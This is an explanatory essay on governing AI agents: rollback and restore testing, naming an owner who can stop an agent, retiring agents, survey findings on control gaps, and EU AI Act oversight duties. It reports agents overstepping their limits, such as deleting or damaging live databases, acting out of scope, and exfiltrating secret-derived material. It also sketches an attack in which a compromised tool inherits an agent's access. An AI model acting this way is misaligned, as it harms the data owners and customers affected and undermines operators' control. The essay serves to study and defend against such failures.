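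*Cordon* (2026) built such a system, which took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to undo a failed run over 15 trials. The trials replayed fixed sequences of actions without a model, to isolate the time taken by the rollback itself. In separate tests with a model, an agent used 23.6% to 28.4% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) with the system than without it. This was partly because the system's checks stopped some unsafe runs early, such as attempts to send out material derived from a secret, whereas the ordinary agent carried on. An operator whose agent rarely does anything unsafe should expect a smaller saving.

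An agent that continues after a rollback also needs a record of what happened. If the system restores the files but not the agent's working context, the agent may act as though its undone edits were still there. If it restores both and keeps nothing else, the agent may repeat the mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores both and adds a memory of the failed attempt.

This work is promising for files, databases and anything else inside the operator's own systems, but much less so once an action reaches somebody else's. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works included any form of rollback. That total combines three things: correcting what the agent has stored, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment. The third was rarer still. The survey also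 points out that a system can reverse the consequences of a bad record only if it logged, at the time, which actions relied on that record. Without that log, the illustrator wouldn't know which invoices to correct after finding a wrong price in the agent's notes.

### What organisations report

In a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, 88% said they couldn't roll back agent actions without disrupting their systems (Rubrik, 2026). Rubrik, which announced the result in an April 2026 press release, sells backup and recovery products.

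The full report, Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent* (2026), gives 88% as the share of its 1,625 respondents who wanted, rather than lacked, an "undo" button that would reverse specific agent actions without a full system reset. None reported having one, which would put the share without it at 100%. The report's summary, however, says that "nearly all" leaders lack the ability.

Another survey makes "none" hard to accept. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) surveyed 804 senior decision-makers at large companies that use agents, and 30% said they had robust, fully tested rollback. Another 43% said their recovery processes didn't cover all agents or all types of incident. The two surveys probably asked about different things. A company that can restore last night's database has rollback in the ordinary sense, but it can't necessarily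 isolate the changes one agent has made since then, the harder task that EvoUndo tested.

Rubrik also supported the Economist Enterprise survey, and it has an obvious interest in showing demand for rollback. In August 2025 it introduced Agent Rewind, a product that tracks and reverses agents' actions, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Rubrik Hits 'Undo' on AI Agent Mistakes* (2025) reported. That interest doesn't make the survey's answers false. The safest reading is that most large organisations with agents in production have no rollback they would call fully tested. The 88% is too ambiguous to cite as the share who can't undo an agent's actions.

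### Whether a tested restore is the cheapest place to start

Recovery is worth testing for a hobbyist, even though large companies often don't test theirs, mainly because it takes her so little effort. Approval requests and monitoring need attention for as long as the agent runs, while an automatic copy needs none between tests. Copies also don't make the agent less useful, as narrower permissions are often said to do. And they work just as well if the illustrator deletes the folder herself or her laptop breaks.

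If she spends an hour setting up the copies and fifteen minutes every three months testing them, the work takes two hours in the first year and one hour in each later year. If losing her artwork and client records would take up 100 hours of her time, the copies save time on average once the chance of losing the files, from any cause, exceeds 2% in the first year and 1% a year after that. If she could recreate everything in an hour, the copies would never save time, so someone running an agent on an empty spare laptop can reasonably skip them.

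Restore tests show whether data can be recovered, though it may be tempting to skip them. Lemkin had a working rollback and nearly believed it didn't exist, while Crane had recent backups that he couldn't use when he needed them. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a third case, in which an agent mistook a live database for a test one and the backups saved only part of the data. A trial restore would have shown Lemkin that his rollback worked, and it could have revealed the gaps in the backups in the third case.

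A restore test should assume that the live system has vanished, along with everything the agent's login can reach, and rebuild from whatever is left. If Crane had restored a backup while the original volume was still there, it would probably have worked, but he would have learned nothing about what happens when the volume is gone. Railway can restore a database as a second copy while the first keeps running, so the test needn't endanger the original. The illustrator can run a similar test by copying her files to an external drive, unplugging it so that no login can delete the copies, and opening a few of them on another computer.

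A narrower key rivals copies as the practice that takes the least effort, because she can set it up in about twenty minutes and it needs no upkeep until the agent's job changes. For an agent that only edits her files, copies are probably the better choice, because she doesn't have to work out in advance what the agent should be allowed to do. But hers also sends email and issues refunds, and a copy on a drive would not have got her client list back from the fake accountant. She should replace the key first and set up the copies the same evening.

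## Ownership, and the gap between written and enforced controls

If the illustrator doesn't replace her key and set up her copies, nobody else will. Her clients will complain to her if the agent emails the wrong person, and she can cancel its login as soon as they do. In an organisation, the person who receives the complaint may never have met the person who can cancel the login.

An agent's owner is a named person who answers for what it does and can stop it. A director who would have to explain a leak to customers can't end it if they have no login and don't know who does. A night-shift engineer could stop the agent in seconds, but she may hesitate to hold up the morning's payments if nobody has told her the decision is hers. Naming a department as the owner doesn't work well either, because each member can assume that someone else is dealing with the problem.

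Nearly every hobbyist deployment has an owner by this definition, because one person set it up, runs it and gets the blame. A company's deployment may have no such owner, but a company can name a deputy. The illustrator can't, so nobody can stop her agent while she is on a plane.

### What lapses without an owner

An agent's permissions stay narrow only while someone is prepared to refuse requests to widen them. When an agent stops with a permission error, the person waiting for its output wants the access widened, and the customers whose data it would then reach have no say. Approval gates come under the same one-sided pressure. If the usual approver is on holiday and forty payments are waiting, a colleague may set the gate to approve everything "just for this week". An owner has a reason to consider the customers and to restore the gate when the week ends.

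Lapses in monitoring and recovery are harder to notice, because skipping these tasks doesn't delay anyone's work. If nobody runs a restore test, no error message appears. An alert can also arrive without reaching anyone responsible, as happened at first with OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal.

Some controls work for a while without an owner. A $50 refund cap will hold for years if nobody touches it, but eventually somebody will ask for $500, and whoever handles the request has to know why the cap is there. *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a planning template for security teams that use AI, lists an accountable person for each workflow and the events that should prompt a new decision about how freely the AI may act. Like the triggers for deferred work, these events are useful only if someone notices them.

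### Who should own an agent

Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should own the outcome, while the chief information security officer (CISO) should own what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. Nandakumara thinks it is a mistake to make the security team the default owner of business decisions, though this happens when an organisation names nobody else.

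Most of this seems right, since a head of finance knows better than a security officer whether a late payment is worse than a wrong one. But his division of responsibility could leave her answering for an agent she can't stop. Even if the security team builds the off switch, she should be able to use it after hours without having to find out who is on call.

Many companies seem to divide the work differently. The security company Cequence had the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) survey 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), chief information or technology officers approve production agents in 54.5% of these organisations, and security chiefs in 15.8%. SecureWorld takes this to mean that security leaders are absent from the decision.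 A more serious problem may be that a technology chief who approves agents for twenty departments is responsible for the technology but not for what each department does with it.

Security chiefs often take the blame. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey of 600 CISOs by the security company Trellix, in which 92% thought their accountability for insider incidents had grown that year and 69% worried about their own liability. Careless and malicious employees also cause insider incidents, so agents can explain only part of these results. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at large companies, in which 37% said AI had made it unclear who owned a decision.

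### From approval to retirement

Suppose one of the illustrator's clients is a publisher with 2,000 staff, where an agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and prepares payments. The head of finance asked for the agent, the chief technology officer approved it, and an engineer built it in two weeks.

Ownership can become unclear as early as setup, when the engineer connects the agent with her own login because it already works. Nearly 11% of the organisations in EMA's survey gave agents the full permissions of whoever deployed them. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals for Aembit, which sells identity controls. The main result is the title of its announcement, *two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions*. If the publisher can't tell which payments the agent made, nobody can properly take responsibility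 for them.

The editorial department then wants the agent to pay photographers too, which requires access to their contracts. The joint government guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026) describes a similar invented case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all of the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

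The publisher would have a chance to catch this if the payment system checked, before each payment, whether the agent may pay that supplier now. If the head of finance withdrew the permission this morning, the next payment would fail. A standing permission isn't rechecked, so a key issued in March still works in November, whatever has changed since. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, only 34% of organisations check authorisation at the moment of action.

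An agent can also lose its owner when people change jobs. When the engineer leaves, the IT department may close her account, which stops the agent and reveals who depended on it. Or the department may keep the account open so that suppliers get paid, and the agent then goes on making payments through a former employee's login. The head of finance may leave too, and her successor may inherit a list of forty systems that doesn't include the agent. Staff changes are probably the most common way to lose an owner, though none of the survey results cited here measure this.

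Finally, the publisher buys accounting software that makes the agent unnecessary. To retire the agent properly, someone has to cancel its logins and keys, remove it from any group that gives it access, switch off its scheduled runs and tell the people who still use its output. That person should also keep the audit records. If the staff only stop using the agent, its keys will keep working for the agent and for anyone who finds them in an old file.

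Organisations seem to be worst at retiring agents. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals for Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents. The Alliance's report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), found that 59% clearly documented what their agents were for and 68% reviewed permissions. But only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. The press release, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), calls the leftover access "retirement debt".

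The pattern makes sense, because people will fill in a form to get a new agent but gain little from closing down an old one. Pilots may be especially easy to forget. According to Cequence's announcement, organisations had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of agent pilots. Stopping a pilot is often the right decision, and is dangerous only if its access remains in place.

It is unclear how many of these pilots still have live access. Cequence wrote that "many" had been real deployments whose credentials nobody cleaned up, SecureWorld changed this to "most", and neither gave a figure. Security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of stalls, and SecureWorld suggested that pilots stopped for this reason were among the most likely to keep their credentials. That is plausible, since a team that couldn't manage an agent's access while it ran may not manage it afterwards, but it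 is an inference, not a survey finding.

Forgetting about a key is much safer if the key expires. The joint guidance recommends replacing long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete. For an agent that runs every day, the publisher could use keys that last three months. Renewing them would take a few minutes, and if a key expired and nobody complained, the publisher would learn that nobody needed the agent.

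### What the surveys can support

Several of the 2026 surveys pair a broad question about confidence or visibility with a narrower one about practice. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* summarises another, from the software company Gravitee.

| Survey for | Who answered | Broad question | Narrower question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes |
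| Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders | 94% were at least somewhat confident that agents had no more access than they needed | 33% gave agents least-privilege access |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | 68% had high confidence in their visibility | 82% had found previously unknown agents in the past year |
| Gravitee | 919 executives and practitioners | 82% of executives said policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions | 21% could see what agents were doing as they ran |

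The drop from the broad answer to the narrow one recurs in surveys with different sponsors and samples, so it is more credible than any single percentage. But some of the drop comes from the wording. A manager can honestly claim good visibility and also admit that she can't audit *every* action, which few systems would allow.

The answers to EMA's two questions are harder to reconcile, because both concern access. Since 94% of organisations were confident and 33% used least privilege, at least 61% must have been confident without using it. But nearly half of the 94% were only "somewhat confident", and counting only the 48.5% who were very confident lowers that minimum to about 16%. Another 38% of organisations gave agents broad access but reviewed it periodically, and some of them may have concluded that the work required broad access.

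Headlines can also make a result sound worse than it is. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release said that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, but those enterprises had reported discovering some in the past year, which means they had at least looked. EMA's report concluded that 47% of organisations couldn't reliably list their agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* shows that this includes the 18% who kept a manual list. A manual list can be accurate for a company with six agents, so the 28.2% with only partial visibility are a better measure of the problem.

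Sponsors can influence a survey through its choice of questions, without falsifying anything. Token Security paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey and helped write the questionnaire, though the alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. Cequence sells software that checks authorisation at the moment an agent acts, and its survey asked how many organisations do this. Its co-founder mentioned the product in the version of the announcement published by Global Security Mag. The question is a good one, but sponsors tend to ask about problems they can solve. Published surveys may therefore provide a lot of information about missing software and little about ownership, such as whether anyone has told the head of finance that she is responsible for an agent.

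Self-reporting probably biases the results in the other direction, because few managers understate their own controls. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that 23% of respondents claimed full visibility of their agents, and that Rubrik's researchers thought even this figure was likely too high. The two biases don't cancel out exactly. Admissions such as the lack of a formal retirement process are still fairly believable, since respondents had little reason to invent them. However, the samples aren't random, and even a random sample of 202 would give EMA's 34% a margin of error of six or seven percentage points.

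Incident rates are the least useful of the figures because the surveys can't all have measured the same thing. In the Token survey, 65% reported an agent-related incident in the past year. The figure was 47% in another Cloud Security Alliance survey, run for the security company Zenity, and 88% in Gravitee's. Trellix found that 95% of companies had an insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system. EMA found that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of companies, though more than half of these were near misses.

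### Production as a status

A deployment counts as production because of who relies on it or what it touches, regardless of how carefully the organisation runs it. The surveys suggest that organisations often don't run production deployments with the care the word implies.

In EMA's sample, 46% of organisations were scaling agents across several departments and live workflows. The published figures don't show how many of these checked authorisation at the moment of action. Even if every organisation that did so was in this group, about a quarter of the group would still have relied on something weaker. If checking was as common in this group as elsewhere, about two thirds would have. The Cloud Security Alliance found in a survey for the identity company Strata that 40% of organisations had agents in production, while 18% were highly confident in their systems for managing agents' identities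 and access.

A hobbyist who runs OpenClaw on her laptop gives the agent all of her own permissions. An employee who does the same at a 1,000-person company probably gives the agent access to far more.

Security and governance reviews are one practice that separates organisations from hobbyists. In 67.8% of the organisations EMA surveyed, such a review had delayed or stopped a deployment. A hobbyist who answers only to herself faces no such review. EMA's report treats these delays and stoppages as a sign that governance arrives late and causes friction. That may be true in some cases, but in others the review may have rightly stopped an unsafe deployment, and the survey can't show which was more common.

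Christopher Steffen, who wrote EMA's report, said that most organisations have policies and that the gap is between what is "written down" and what is "enforced". EMA's question about agent identities measures this gap most directly. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 54.5% of organisations required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, while 32.2% required one without enforcing it consistently. So about 37% of the organisations with the rule didn't consistently enforce it.

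However, many organisations have few written rules to enforce. BetaNews' *Over 75 percent of cybersecurity professionals worry about AI agent risks* reports on a survey of more than 1,500 security professionals by Darktrace, another security company, in which only 37% of organisations had a formal policy for deploying AI securely. EMA's respondents came from large organisations that were deploying or evaluating agents, so they may well have been more likely to have a policy. Better enforcement can only help a company that has already written the rule, so it would help the publisher only if its policy says that every agent needs its own login.

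### Duties that bind organisations

Customers, regulators and courts can push an organisation towards ownership, and hobbyists rarely feel any of this pressure.

Contracts are the most common source of responsibility for what an agent does. Suppose the publisher has promised a novelist to keep her unfinished manuscript confidential. If the agent emails it to a stranger, the publisher has broken its promise, just as if an employee had sent it. The illustrator works alone, but she has probably made similar promises about unreleased cover art.

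Data protection law makes a similar distinction. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, such as using an agent to sort your own holiday photographs, but not a freelancer's use of a client list. An organisation that decides how to use personal data must be able to show that it complies, and it must report many breaches to a regulator within a set time of becoming aware of them. Both duties are difficult to meet if nobody keeps or reads an audit record.

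Nandakumara, a vendor's executive, told Zorz that financial services are furthest ahead, because Britain's senior managers regime and the Australian regulator APRA both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. The British regime is older than AI agents, but it makes senior managers answerable for areas of a firm's business, so whoever is responsible for lending would presumably be accountable for an agent that assesses loans.

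*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act imposes a duty close to ownership on deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Authority matters most here, since an overseer without it cannot intervene.

The duty applies only to deployers of AI for high-risk uses. The Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. The illustrator is a deployer because she uses her agent for work, but filing invoices isn't a high-risk use. Using an agent to rank job applicants could count as high-risk.

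The oversight duty also doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the wording of the duty didn't change. A company that had planned to appoint its overseers by August 2026 has sixteen more months. A deferral with a firm date is better than most, but an unsupervised agent can harm people in the meantime.

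Even a duty in force can produce ownership that exists only on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams often treat an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. The publisher could run a better test by phoning the head of finance unannounced and asking her to stop the payment agent. The agent has an owner if she stops it within two minutes, but not if she has to ask which agent is meant.

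### What the official guidance puts first

The six agencies' joint guidance is the nearest thing to an agreed official position on agents, though it isn't law. Before turning to particular controls, the agencies recommend that organisations fit agents into their existing security arrangements, never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering alternatives to an agent, including dropping a low-value process.

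Starting with the choice of task is sensible, because an agent that never touches anything important needs fewer other controls. But this is far from current practice. CISA noted that agents are already spreading through mission-critical systems, and an organisation that followed the advice literally would have to switch many of them off. Many readers will probably treat it as a goal to work towards.

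The agencies recommend that policies define legal accountability and risk ownership and clearly assign responsibility for errors, but an organization can write such a policy without anyone acting on it. They also advise keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are actually running, and denying access to any that aren't listed. That advice is harder to satisfy with a written policy alone. If each entry also had to name an owner, the next comparison would reveal any agent whose owner had left.

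### More work for operators, or safer defaults from vendors

Most advice on agents gives operators more work. The best argument for this is that only the operator knows what the agent is for. A vendor can't know, for instance, that the publisher's agent should pay photographers but never change their contracts. Operators also made the promises to their customers, so it seems fair that they do the work of keeping them. Nandakumara argues that "the vendor is never the answer", because regulators and courts have consistently held the organisation that switched an agent on responsible for what it does.

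But asking more of operators has drawbacks, including some for security. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes interviews that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, held with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of these organisations still put work that takes days through reviews designed for six-month projects. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and the agents they run have no official owner. AWS earns money when companies adopt AI quickly, so it has a reason to dislike slow reviews. The argument is still persuasive because it also explains how unknown agents could turn up in companies with strict policies.

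Organisations can speed up reviews without weakening them. Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, decides which controls a project needs by asking a few questions, such as whether it involves personal data and whether a human must stay involved. A harmless experiment can then avoid the full procedure. In the survey Pogorelec describes, 87% of decision-makers wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval and control.

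Safer defaults protect operators who do nothing. As a made-up example, suppose 100,000 operators each need twenty minutes to close the same security gap. That would take about 33,000 hours in total, and many operators would never do it. If the vendor instead closes the gap in 2,000 hours, and one operator in ten spends twenty minutes reopening it for a good reason, the total is about 5,300 hours and the other operators are protected. Some vendors have made such changes, usually after an embarrassing incident. OpenClaw's gateway now rejects unauthenticated outside connections, Railway delays deletions, and Claude Code screens actions automatically.

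Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, cite tests in which OpenClaw's default protections had an average defence rate of 17% across 47 attack scenarios. The scenarios were designed to cause trouble, so the figure doesn't predict what happens in ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues wrote plain instructions for users without technical training and built an add-on "skill" that changes key security settings for them.

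This makes the operator's work much easier, but it reaches only people already worried enough to look for it. It also requires them to trust an add-on, and the same paper warns about malicious ones. It cites a study of 67,453 skills submitted to OpenClaw's marketplace, in which three scanners agreed on only 0.69% of the skills that at least one of them had flagged. A non-technical user is unlikely to be able to tell a protective skill from a harmful one, so it would be better if OpenClaw came with the same settings.

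Defaults have weaknesses too. A vendor has to choose one setting for everybody, and people switch off protections that get in their way. For example, a delay on deletions is a nuisance to a company that has promised to erase a customer's data today. A reassuring default can also lead an operator to assume that the vendor has handled everything, including things it couldn't have known about. Vendors also have mixed motives, since an agent that works immediately is easier to sell than one that begins by refusing things. If operators always bear the loss, as Nandakumara says, then by Ross Anderson's argument about incentives, vendors will probably invest too little in preventing it.

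Vendors should therefore probably handle the settings that nearly everyone needs to be the same, such as authentication on a control page or backups that survive when the original is deleted. Operators have to handle whatever depends on the agent's purpose, but they still need the vendor to offer narrow permissions and make them easy to find.

The operator has to assign an owner, but a vendor could make that step harder to skip. A platform could refuse to issue a key for live data until someone enters an owner's name and an expiry date, and it could email the owner before the key expires. The platform couldn't check that the owner knows they've been named, but they would find out from the first email.
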